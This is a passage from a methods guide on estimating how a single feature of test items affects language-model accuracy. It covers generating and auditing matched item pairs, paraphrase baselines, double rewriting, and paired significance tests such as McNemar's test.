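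A more formal approach is to decide in advance what should change along with the feature. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) did this for texts that a model has to rate, such as job applicants' personal statements. They wrote down a causal model in which, for example, gender influences education and work experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality. GPT-4o then wrote each statement from a list of these properties, a description of the author (the persona), and an outline taken from a real statement.

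The second text of a pair used the same persona, outline and random inputs as the first, but with one property changed and everything that depends on it recalculated. GPT-4o then wrote the text again. Changing an applicant's gender could also change their education, so the pair measures the total effect of gender, including any effect through education. The temperature had to be 0, because otherwise GPT-4o often told an entirely different story the second time.

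Toker and colleagues argue that a language model editing a text directly has to guess what else should change. When they compared edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro with the rewritten texts, the edits predicted the measured effects worse than looking up a similar text with the other value of the property. The average error was 0.55 for the edits and 0.34 for the best lookup method, where 0 is perfect. This comparison favors lookup, since the texts it finds came from the same causal model and the same writer as the rewritten texts. Still, it shows that a plausible edit can produce a quite different pair from the one an evaluator has defined.

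Their method controls the instructions GPT-4o receives but not the words it writes, so changing one property can alter the phrasing anywhere in a text of 300 words or more. The text may also fail to express the property. Human readers gave the texts 4.85 out of 5 for fluency, but in the personal statements they could find or infer only 84.7% of the intended properties. Templated text is stiff but always contains the fact that the evaluator put in.

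### Covering the item population

A generator can make as many pairs as the evaluator wants, but only of the kinds its rules allow. Opedal and colleagues' generator always states numbers outright, so it cannot produce "Bob gave away as many apples as Carol has". In all three tests, each step also needs at most one earlier result.

A generator that allows steps combining several results should check that no amount has two different values. The first version of the paper illustrates the generator with such a problem, about Annie's watches, and its sentences contradict each other. Annie has twice as many watches as Edward, who has 2, then buys 3 and sells 4, so she has 3 left. But Maggie has 2 boxes of 4 watches, which is 7 more than Annie has, so Annie must have 1. None of the three tests uses problems with such steps.

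Editing real questions covers a much wider range of features, including any that an evaluator can describe in a sentence. But the number of underlying stories may be small. Cui and colleagues started with a random sample of 50 test questions and accepted 192 edits of GSM8K questions, so many of their pairs share a question. They also accepted an edited question only if the checking models could solve it, which could remove some of the hardest edits. If a feature makes some questions too hard for those models, the remaining pairs would understate its effect.

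Even with a generator, random sampling may produce few pairs of an unusual kind. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, a study of which numbers and names models prefer. They made pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible on the others, then used K-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into groups with similar values, to choose pairs from across the range of the other features.

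For word problems, an evaluator could generate 10,000 candidate pairs, sort them into 50 groups by length, number of steps and size of the numbers, and take 10 pairs from each group. This gives 500 pairs, with rare kinds of problem as well represented as common ones. The evaluator can then calculate the average for the original mix by weighting each group by its share of that mix.

Matching on every other feature is sometimes impossible. Blumer and colleagues list several features of numbers, including being a multiple of 2, of 5 and of 10. A number is a multiple of 10 exactly when it is a multiple of both 2 and 5, so two numbers that match on the first two features must also match on the third. They report that being a multiple of 10 raises a number's chance of being chosen by 31 to 35 points, but this increase must include the effect of being even, of being a multiple of 5, or of both.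 Before generating pairs, an evaluator should check whether the features to be held fixed determine the feature to be varied.

Their study also gives some support for using regressions. A regression fitted to randomly chosen comparisons predicted the matched-pair results with an average error of about 5 points for numbers and 8 for names. But a three-digit number has far fewer properties than a word problem, and those properties are easier to measure.

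For a narrow feature such as wording or a carry, the main estimate should usually come from generated pairs, because the evaluator can say exactly what else changes. A smaller set of edited real questions can show whether the effect also appears in ordinary text. For a feature that templates can't express, such as whether a problem needs outside knowledge, editing real questions may be the only practical choice.

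### Items in the training data

A model that saw a problem during training may remember the answer, in which case the feature is unlikely to affect its accuracy. This is one reason Opedal and colleagues wrote new problems instead of using those from studies of children. If their problems become training data for later models, an evaluator can run the generator again, but the new problems will have the same sentence patterns.

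Stolfo and colleagues name as a key limitation that the model may have seen their problems in training, because their templates come from public collections. Putting new numbers in each problem reduces this risk, since a memorized answer to the original will usually be wrong for the new version. The model may still have learned from the original story which operation to use.

Memorization biases the comparison most when a pair consists of a public question and an edited version, because only the public question can be in the training data. Suppose a model remembers the answers to 10% of the original questions and can solve 60% of the rest, as well as 60% of the edited ones. It gets 64% of the originals right (10% from memory, plus 60% of the other 90%), so the edit appears to lower accuracy by 4 points even though it has no effect. When Cui and colleagues edit questions to make them easier,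 the same bias makes the improvement look smaller. An evaluator can avoid most of this bias by giving both items new names and numbers, so that neither is the published question.

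## Checking that only the feature changed

The grammar correction in Opedal and colleagues' generator sometimes turned an inconsistent sentence into a consistent one. In the problem about Clara and Hugo, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have replaced "Clara has 6 more brushes than Hugo" with "Hugo has 6 fewer brushes than Clara". The answer is still 17 and the text reads well, so nobody who read this problem alone would notice a mistake. But both items in the pair now have consistent wording, so comparing them can't measure the effect of inconsistent wording.

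### Filters and manual audits

To catch such changes, Opedal and colleagues compared each corrected problem with its template text. They discarded the problem if the number of sentences had changed or the relational words, such as "more", no longer matched. This catches the example above, where "more" became "fewer", but it would miss a correction that swapped the names and kept "more". For example, "Hugo has 6 more brushes than Clara" passes both checks, but the answer is now 23 + 6 = 29, while the answer key still has 17.

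An evaluator can easily add stricter checks because the generator stores every name and number. One check is that the names and numbers appear in the same order as in the template text. Another is that the two finished items are identical except for the sentence that carries the feature. The model corrects each item separately, so it may rephrase a shared sentence in only one of them.

Filters catch only the errors someone has thought of, so Opedal and colleagues also read a sample from each of their three tests. Three of the researchers independently checked the same 10 examples. If they found any error, they changed the generator and started again. Once a set of 10 passed, they checked another 90, 30 each. An example passed if the correction had changed only spelling and grammar and the pair had the properties the test required. They found no errors in any of the three samples of 100, and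 then generated 400 more pairs for each test.

If an evaluator checks a random sample of 100 pairs and finds no faulty ones, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a share p of all pairs is faulty, a random sample of n pairs contains no faulty ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 100, this probability falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. The upper limit on the error rate is close to 3/n, so an evaluator who wants to rule out error rates above 1% has to check about 300 pairs without finding a faulty one.

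The limit for this audit is probably somewhat higher. The authors went on to the other 90 examples only after a set of 10 had passed, so those 10 were bound to be clean and shouldn't count towards the limit. The 90 clean examples alone give a limit of 3.3%. Only one author read each of the 90, and if a reader notices only half of the errors, the limit doubles to about 6.5%.

### Language models as auditors

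Reading hundreds of pairs is slow, so many researchers now use language models to check them. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, needed thousands of text pairs in which one property changed and another stayed the same, such as biographies with a different gender but the same occupation. Two models each received the texts of every pair in random order, without being told which was edited or what was supposed to differ. They classified each property as the same or different and flagged any other changes. Klein kept an edit only if both models accepted it.

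The judges accepted 93% of the gender swaps, 58% of the edits that added or removed a negation in a product review, and only 13% of one set of automatic identity-term swaps. Klein tested the judges on planted errors and, where possible, against human labels, which is a good way to measure how many errors a judge misses. The judges still accepted some flawed edits. Two language models reread the accepted negation edits and rated 12% to 22% of them as flawed, for example because "not good" had become the stronger "bad".

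Judges can also check whether a text expresses the intended feature more strongly than other features. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) generated user messages that were each meant to express one cognitive bias, such as overconfidence about deadlines. Three models rated how strongly each message expressed the intended bias and other biases. To pass, a message had to score at least 3 out of 5 for the intended bias and at least 1.5 points higher for that bias than for any other.

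Another option is to ask a judge an open question about how the two versions differ. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited real prompts to find out what caused a model's behavior. They had a judge describe how each edited prompt differed from the original and flag edits that changed several things at once, which removed about 10% of their claims. The judge did not know what effect each edit had. A judge who knew might look harder for faults in edits with surprising results.

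Every filter also changes which problems are measured. If the judges accept 58% of the edits, the CATE covers only the problems whose edits passed, which may be shorter or simpler than the rest. An evaluator should therefore report the share accepted and finish filtering before looking at the tested model's answers.

### What undetected errors do to the estimate

How much an undetected error matters depends on its kind. In an invented example, a model solves 80% of items in consistent wording and 60% in inconsistent wording, and 5% of the pairs contain an error. Assume that errors are equally likely in every pair and that the model's wrong answers never match an incorrect answer key.

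| Error in 5% of pairs | Consistent | Inconsistent | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| The inconsistent item has become consistent | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| The labels of the two items are swapped | 79% | 61% | 18 points |
| The answer key is wrong for both items | 76% | 57% | 19 points |
| The answer key is wrong for the inconsistent item only | 80% | 57% | 23 points |
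| The answer key is wrong for the consistent item only | 76% | 60% | 16 points |

If the correction step undoes the edit in a share e of the pairs, those pairs have an effect of zero, and the measured effect is (1 − e) × CATE. An error rate of 3% would reduce an effect of 20 points to 19.4, which hardly matters. These errors can't create an effect where there is none or reverse its sign. They could shrink it by more than the formula suggests if the correction step tends to undo the edits that would have had the largest effects, such as those in long and awkward sentences.

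Wrong answer keys on one side are more dangerous. They lower the measured accuracy on that side by the share of wrong keys times the true accuracy, even if the feature has no effect. With chain-of-thought prompting, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct solved 97.0% of Opedal and colleagues' problems without a carry and 94.6% of those with one. Wrong keys on 2.5% of the carry problems would be enough to produce this 2.4-point difference, and an audit that finds no errors in 100 pairs can't rule that out. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but when accuracy is high and the effect is small, the answer keys deserve more checking than the wording.

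An evaluator can find most wrong answer keys by having several strong models solve the finished items, then reading every item on which the models agree with each other but not with the key. Repairing these items is better than discarding every item the models get wrong, because discarding them would also remove the hardest items.

### Compound edits and the paraphrase baseline

Even an edit without mistakes can be a compound edit, which changes more than the feature. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on language models that act as judges, divides the difference between two paired results into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the quality the judge is supposed to rate, other side effects of the rewriting, and random noise. An audit can find the accidental changes, which for word problems would be things like a different answer. The other side effects are harder to deal with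 because almost any edit has them.

Yang and colleagues show how much rewording alone can change a model's answers. In their gender-swap test on medical exam questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so most of the changes in the gender-swap test probably had nothing to do with gender. A 70-billion-parameter version changed fewer answers, 7.4% for gender and 6.0% for rewording. That difference was small but statistically significant.

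Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing every edit with a *paraphrase baseline*, which measures how often the model's answer changes when the text is reworded but keeps its meaning. The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. In one of their experiments, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers to a question about managing symptoms at home, while paraphrases that changed 60% altered 14%. If the sizes didn't match, that difference alone would make a small edit look harmless or a large one look harmful.

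They measure the share of tokens that the edit changed, then have GPT-5.2 paraphrase the original until it has changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. After 50 failed attempts, they use the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed the target. In a 58-token question from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the gender swap changes one token, and the matching paraphrase replaces "somewhat" with "fairly".

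Yang and colleagues used this baseline to repeat part of MedPerturb, which had reported that language models react to a patient's gender and writing style. They took 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care, and edited them by swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases, or adding colorful language. With two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests. Only 5 showed significantly more change than the paraphrases did, and all 5 were for colorful language on the smaller model.

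A method that finds so little might be too weak, so they also ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender again but asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, far above the baseline. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was just past the significance threshold. The method therefore detects very large effects and gives few false alarms, but these controls don't show whether it would detect a moderate effect in 100 cases.

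Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrase may itself change the meaning, especially in medical text, where a small shift in emphasis can matter. If it does, the baseline is too high and hides real effects. They therefore read a null result as "no different from paraphrasing", which is a weaker claim than "no effect". Large edits are also hard to match in size. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came close enough to the target size, and the rest changed too little. This may have made the colorful edits look more different from paraphrasing, although half of their paraphrases made at least 97% of the target amount of change.

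The choice of baseline can change the measured effect. On the question about managing symptoms at home, colorful language changed the smaller model's answers 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrases did. When Yang and colleagues instead compared colorful language with adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment", the difference was 26 points.

### Whether the objection applies to a difference in accuracy

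Most of these results are about how often or how much a model's output changes, regardless of direction. A CATE is much less vulnerable, because it takes the direction into account. Suppose an evaluator makes three kinds of edit to the same 1,000 problems (the numbers are invented):

| Edit | Right only before the edit | Right only after the edit | Pairs with a changed result | Fall in accuracy |
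|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14.0% | 0.0 points |
| Edit A | 75 | 74 | 14.9% | 0.1 points |
| Edit B | 110 | 39 | 14.9% | 7.1 points |

Edit B lowers accuracy by 7.1 points, while the paraphrase doesn't lower it at all. An evaluator who compared only the share of changed results might dismiss edit B along with edit A, because both are equally close to the paraphrase on that measure. In general, the mean difference in correctness equals the effect of the feature plus the *mean* side effect. If the side effects help as often as they hurt, their mean is zero and they only make the estimate less precise. If 14% of results changed at random in 500 pairs, the chance error would typically be about 1.7 points, and it would shrink with more pairs.

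The direction of the swap also matters in an example from Yang and colleagues, who asked Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. But when they took the direction of the swap into account, they found that making the person female reliably lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. For most biographies, Qwen's probability of "professor" was so far from 50% that the shift rarely changed its answer, so a CATE on accuracy would have been small here too.

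Side effects cancel only if neither version's wording is easier on average. That is plausible when the same people wrote all the templates, but much less so when one text is an original and the other is a language model's edit of it. Rewording can push a model mostly in one direction, as Yang and colleagues found when they repeated Q-Pain, a study of how likely a model is to deny pain treatment to patients of different races and genders. They tested GPT-2 Large, a weak model by current standards, on 50 patient descriptions and averaged the signed changes in the probability of denial. All 28 of their paraphrase comparisons showed a significant shift before correction for multiple testing, and 18 did after it.

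A side effect that comes with one particular phrase doesn't cancel out either. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) filled sentence templates with different racial groups and asked models to classify the sentiment. Most of the models they trained for this task misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often for white people than for other groups. The researchers doubt that this reflects real hostility. American texts usually mention that someone is white less often than they mention other races, so the researchers hypothesize that the errors arise because phrases like "a White cartoonist" are unusual. If they are right, every sentence about white people has the same side effect, and adding more sentences from these templates would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

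### Several wordings for each feature value

The simplest protection against such phrases is to write several templates for each value of the feature and report the effect for each pair of templates. If five pairs of templates give effects of 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 points, the choice of words hardly matters. If they give 1, 2, 3, 29 and 30 points, the average is also 13, but something in two of the template pairs probably causes most of it. When the effects vary this much, the number of templates matters more than the number of problems, because 500 pairs of items from one pair of templates still test only one choice of words.

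Testing different wordings can also help identify what the feature is. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code contained a function whose two parameters were named "max" and "min", which was misleading given what it calculated. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. That result alone has several possible explanations, such as the length of the names. But "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not, so names that suggest a range probably cause it.

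They also had an agent redo each edit from a description, without seeing the original edited text, and kept the roughly 90% of claims that held up. An evaluator could do the same with word problems by giving a second person the definition of the feature and asking them to write new templates. If the effect disappears with the new templates, it was caused by something specific to the old ones.

More templates won't help with a property that all of them share, such as the order of the names in the wording test. The evaluator has to vary that property separately.

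### Adding a third version

When the evaluator edits existing problems, a paraphrase of each original can serve as a third version. Suppose the model solves 82% of the originals, 79% of the paraphrases and 74% of the edited problems. The edit lowers accuracy by 8 points and paraphrasing lowers it by 3, which leaves 5 points for the feature:

(82 − 74) − (82 − 79) = 79 − 74 = 5

Subtracting the paraphrase baseline cancels out the accuracy on the originals. The corrected effect is therefore the difference in accuracy between the edited problems and the paraphrased ones, both of which are reworded versions of the same text. This correction is valid only if the paraphrase has the same side effects on average as the edit, so the two should change a similar amount of text and have the same writer.

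An easier version of this idea is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. *ACE-Align* (2026) describes an experiment on how a survey respondent's profile influences a model's answers. Changing the respondent's education shifted the answers much more than changing an ID letter or a name's initial. These placebo edits show that the model doesn't react equally to every edit, but they are too small to be a baseline for an edit that rewrites a whole sentence.

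When a feature adds text to an item, the comparison also needs a version with neutral text added. Weerasekara and colleagues studied whether a biased message from a user makes a model's later decisions more biased. They tested each model with no message, a neutral message and a biased message, and scored the strength of its bias from 0 to 1. The change in score from no message to a neutral one is the *presence effect*, and the change from a neutral message to a biased one is the *content effect*. The two add up to the total change.

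| Model | Presence effect | Content effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

The presence of any message made both Llama and GPT-4o more biased, and the biased content partly or fully reversed that increase. With only two conditions, an evaluator would have concluded that biased messages make Llama more biased and leave GPT-4o unaffected. The presence and content effects had opposite signs in seven of the eight models, although in one of those seven the content effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

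The same design works for accuracy. To test whether an irrelevant number lowers a model's accuracy, an evaluator could compare a problem with no extra sentence, the same problem with "Hugo's sister lives near the school" added, and the same problem with "Hugo's sister is 11 years old" added. If accuracy is 85% with no extra sentence, 82% with the neutral one and 70% with the one containing a number, the extra sentence lowers accuracy by 3 points and the number lowers it by another 12.

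### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed an estimator for cases where a language model does the editing. They study reward models, which score the quality of a text and are used to train other models. Their rewriter, GPT-4o, tends to correct typos even when told to change something else, so the difference between an original and its rewrite includes those corrections. They therefore rewrite the text a second time, back to its original feature value, and compare the two rewrites.

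Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be the rewriter's version of y with the feature set to w, where 1 means that the text has the feature and 0 means that it doesn't. For a text that originally has the feature, the usual estimate with one rewrite is

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

and the estimate with two rewrites is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

For a text that originally lacks the feature, the estimate with two rewrites is

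R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

RATE estimates the average treatment effect by averaging over all texts. To measure the effect on accuracy, an evaluator would replace the score R with correctness Y.

Reber and colleagues tested this with a feature that should have no effect: whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One review beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite without the initial vowel began "Great to see some", and its second rewrite, which restored the vowel, began "It was great". Both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the error in the one-rewrite estimate grew as they added typos, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close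 to zero.

Their proof that the errors cancel needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so it has to correct typos equally often when it adds the feature and when it removes it. The side effects must also add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the feature. The score can then be written as f(w) + g(s), where f(w) is the part that depends on the feature and on everything the rewriter never changes, and g(s) is the part that depends on the side effects s. The difference between the two rewrites is

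f(1) − f(0) + g(s₂) − g(s₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the side effects in the first and second rewrite. Since both come from the same distribution, g(s₂) − g(s₁) is zero on average, which leaves the effect of the feature. With one rewrite, the original's typos take the place of s₂, and nothing cancels them.

The additive assumption is doubtful for accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems in consistent wording and 75% in inconsistent wording, and the rewriter also makes every problem clearer. This might raise the figures to 97% and 85%. Comparing the rewrites would then give an effect of 12 points instead of 20, which is correct for the clearer problems but not for the original ones. To see whether this is a risk, the evaluator can compare the originals with their second rewrites. Both have the same feature value, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rewriting.

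For some features, a second rewrite can't undo the first. If the rewriter removes the shirts from a shopping problem and then has to add a category again, it may add hats at a different price, which creates a new problem with a new answer. The estimator is better suited to features such as tone or formality, which a second rewrite can restore.

A second rewrite would not have solved the problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo's corrections either. A rewriter that tends to turn inconsistent sentences into consistent ones makes more mistakes in one direction than in the other, which violates the assumption about direction. Some rewrites meant to be inconsistent would be consistent, and a second rewrite would leave them consistent. The evaluator still has to check the wording and answer key of both rewrites.

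## Estimating the effect and its uncertainty

With the pairs checked, the evaluator runs the model on both items of each one and counts four kinds of result. Suppose a model answers 500 pairs from the wording test like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Right with inconsistent wording | Wrong with inconsistent wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with consistent wording | 300 | 80 | 380 |
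| Wrong with consistent wording | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 330 | 170 | 500 |

The model's accuracy is 76% with consistent wording and 66% with inconsistent wording, so the estimated CATE is 10 percentage points. The 110 discordant pairs alone give the same estimate, (80 − 30)/500 = 0.10.

### The standard error

Another 500 pairs from the same generator would give a slightly different estimate. The *standard error* measures how much such estimates typically vary. To calculate it, let D be the difference in correctness within a pair, which is 1, −1 or 0. The variance of D is the mean of D² minus the square of the mean of D. Since D² is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for every other pair, its mean is simply the share of discordant pairs. With b and c for the two discordant counts and n for the number of pairs:

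variance of D = (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² = 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21

standard error = √(0.21/500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from 6.0 to 14.0 points. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true CATE. The interval covers random variation in which pairs the generator produced and in how the model answered them, but not errors from faulty pairs or wrong answer keys.

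A common mistake is to treat the two sets of 500 items as unrelated and add their variances:

√((0.76 × 0.24 + 0.66 × 0.34)/500) = √(0.4068/500) = 0.0285

This gives a standard error of 2.85 points and an interval from 4.4 to 15.6. The interval is too wide because the two items in a pair tend to be easy or hard together. The model solved both items in 60% of the pairs, but if the two results in a pair were unrelated, it would have solved both in 0.76 × 0.66 = 50.2%. The difference between these shares, 0.0984, is the covariance. Subtracting it twice from 0.4068 gives 0.21 again. Miller calls this reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra data.

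### Tests of whether the effect is zero

Researchers often also report a *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true effect were zero. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

The *paired t-test*, which Opedal and colleagues used, divides the mean difference by its standard error. Here the result is 10/2.05 = 4.9, well above the 1.96 needed for significance with this many pairs.

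*McNemar's test* uses only the discordant pairs. If the feature had no effect on average, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor either wording, like the toss of a fair coin, and the evaluator would expect about 55 of each kind instead of 80 and 30. The test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 50/√110 = 4.8

Some software prints the square of McNemar's statistic, 22.7. The unsquared statistic is slightly smaller than the t-statistic because McNemar's test uses the variance that D would have without an effect, 0.22 instead of 0.21. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives both variances and shows that they differ only by the square of the effect. The two tests therefore nearly always agree unless the effect is very large or there are few discordant pairs.

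The *paired bootstrap* uses simulation instead of the formula. A program draws 500 pairs at random from the 500 observed ones, with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the effect in this sample, then repeats both steps perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Wang shows that this method has the same variance as the formula above, which is 0.21 per pair in this example. The program has to keep the two results of each pair together, because drawing them separately would give the unpaired standard error of 2.85. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, and an evaluator with 110 discordant pairs can do without it. It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the ratio of two effects.

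### Few discordant pairs

McNemar's z uses a normal approximation to the coin tosses, which is poor when there are few tosses. The *exact* version of the test instead adds up the probabilities of every number of heads from zero to the smaller of b and c in b + c tosses of a fair coin, then doubles the sum. The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the smaller count from this result, which halves that count's contribution.

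Opedal and colleagues report a p-value of 0.014 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct's 2.4-point difference on the carry test. Among 500 pairs, only discordant counts of 18 and 6 fit both the accuracies and this p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reanalyzes a smaller study, of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had overly sensitive airways only after the transplant, and one only before.

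| Test | Mixtral, 18 and 6 | Children, 7 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.014 | 0.030 |
| McNemar | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| McNemar, mid-p | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| McNemar, exact | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| McNemar with continuity correction | 0.025 | 0.077 |

The *continuity correction* in the last row subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts, which brings the ordinary test's results closer to those of the exact test.

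The exact test is usually the wrong choice. With 8 discordant pairs, a 7 to 1 split has an exact p-value of 0.070 and an 8 to 0 split has one of 0.008, and no p-value between these is possible. Only an 8 to 0 split is significant at the 5% level, so the test gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it misses more real effects.

Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for the mid-p test, and 4.3% for the ordinary McNemar test. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, while the ordinary test's rate did in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend either the mid-p or the ordinary test, and advise against ever using the exact test or the continuity correction.

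With hundreds of pairs, the choice of test matters less. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated datasets of 500 pairs each, with different accuracies and correlations. All four versions of McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap had false alarm rates within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When the effect was large enough that the tests should have detected it 80% of the time, the ordinary test, the mid-p test and the bootstrap typically detected it 79% of the time, and the other two versions of McNemar's test 76%. For small samples, Fagerland and colleagues' results are the better guide.

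Even in a large sample, the ordinary and exact tests can disagree about significance when the p-value is close to 0.05. Kotawala compared two models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. The calculation is the same as for comparing one model on two versions of each question. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. The p-value was 0.049 with the ordinary test and 0.054 with the exact one. By the formula above, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 0.003 to 0.913 percentage points. Readers learn much more from this interval than from whether the result counts as significant.

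For most studies, the evaluator can report a confidence interval calculated from the paired variance, with a p-value from either the t-test or McNemar's test. The mid-p test is safer when there are few discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, switches to the mid-p test when there are fewer than 20 discordant pairs, and that threshold is reasonable.

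None of these methods works when there are no discordant pairs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 99.6% of the problems in the carry test both with and without a carry, and Opedal and colleagues' table has a dash in place of the p-value, probably because the model failed both items in the same two pairs. Every D would then be zero, as would the standard error, so the t-statistic would be zero divided by zero. The bootstrap interval would have zero width. But 500 pairs with no discordant ones are still compatible with a discordance rate of up to about 3/500, or 0.6%, so the true effect could be as large as 0.6 points in either direction.

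### The matched-pair odds ratio

The discordant counts give a second measure of the effect, the *matched-pair odds ratio* b/c, which is 80/30 = 2.67 in the example. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. In *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*, Fay (2020) interprets the ratio using a model in which difficulty varies from pair to pair, but the feature multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor in every pair. Under this model, b/c is the best estimate of that factor.

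An evaluator can therefore predict how the effect in points depends on difficulty. If the model solves an item half the time with inconsistent wording, its odds of success are 1. Consistent wording raises them to 2.67, a probability of 73%, so the effect is 23 points. If the model solves an item 95% of the time with inconsistent wording, consistent wording raises that to 98%, an effect of 3 points. An evaluator who finds a smaller effect on easier problems can use the odds ratio to check whether the difference in difficulty alone would explain it.

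The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/80 + 1/30) = 0.21, so an approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 4.1. The interval becomes very wide when there are few discordant pairs. In an invented example of Fay's with counts of 9 and 2, the ratio is 4.5 and the exact interval runs from about 0.9 to 43.

The odds ratio is a poor substitute for the CATE because it leaves out the pairs with equal results. Counts of 80 and 30 give a ratio of 2.67 whether the evaluator tested 500 pairs or 50,000, but with 50,000 pairs the effect would be only 0.1 points. The ratio also differs from the one calculated from the two accuracies, (0.76/0.24)/(0.66/0.34) = 1.63, which mixes easy and hard pairs. At temperature 0, the model either solves an item or doesn't, so an individual item has no meaningful odds, and the ratio means only that 73% of the discordant pairs favor consistent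 wording.

### What published accuracies leave open

Many papers print two accuracies and their difference, which is not enough to calculate the standard error. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 Turbo solved 90.4% of Opedal and colleagues' consistent problems and 72.4% of the inconsistent ones, or 452 and 362 out of 500. The number of pairs it solved only in consistent wording must therefore exceed the number it solved only in inconsistent wording by 90. Anything between these two extremes would fit:

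| | Both right | Only consistent right | Only inconsistent right | Neither right | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest discordant pairs | 362 | 90 | 0 | 48 | 1.7 points | 14.6 to 21.4 |
| Most discordant pairs | 314 | 138 | 48 | 0 | 2.6 points | 12.9 to 23.1 |

The second extreme is unlikely, since it would mean that the model never failed both items of a pair. The effect is clearly positive at both extremes.

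When the effect is smaller, the missing counts can determine whether there is any evidence of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 89.2% of the consistent problems and 87.8% of the inconsistent ones, a difference of 7 pairs. If the discordant counts were 7 and 0, the exact p-value would be 0.016. If they were 61 and 54, the most that these accuracies allow, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.5. The reported p-value of 0.38 implies that the model had many discordant pairs in both directions, probably about 35 and 28.

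Readers can often work out the counts this way from a p-value printed to two or three digits, but the table gives only "<0.001" for GPT-4 Turbo. The reconstruction also depends on the p-value being right. For the base version of Llama2-70B on the carry test with chain-of-thought prompting, the table reports accuracies of 68.6% and 67.6% and a p-value of 0.850. No set of counts with these accuracies gives a p-value above about 0.78 in a paired t-test, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

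Wang offers a rough estimate for readers who have only the accuracies. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models' accuracies was close to the ordinary standard error of one model's accuracy. This works well for the invented example, where the two accuracies have standard errors of 1.9 and 2.1 points and their difference has a standard error of 2.05. But for GPT-4 Turbo it gives 1.3 or 2.0 points, depending on which accuracy one uses, and 1.3 is below the possible minimum. Wang compared models with similar scores, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's two accuracies are 18 points apart.

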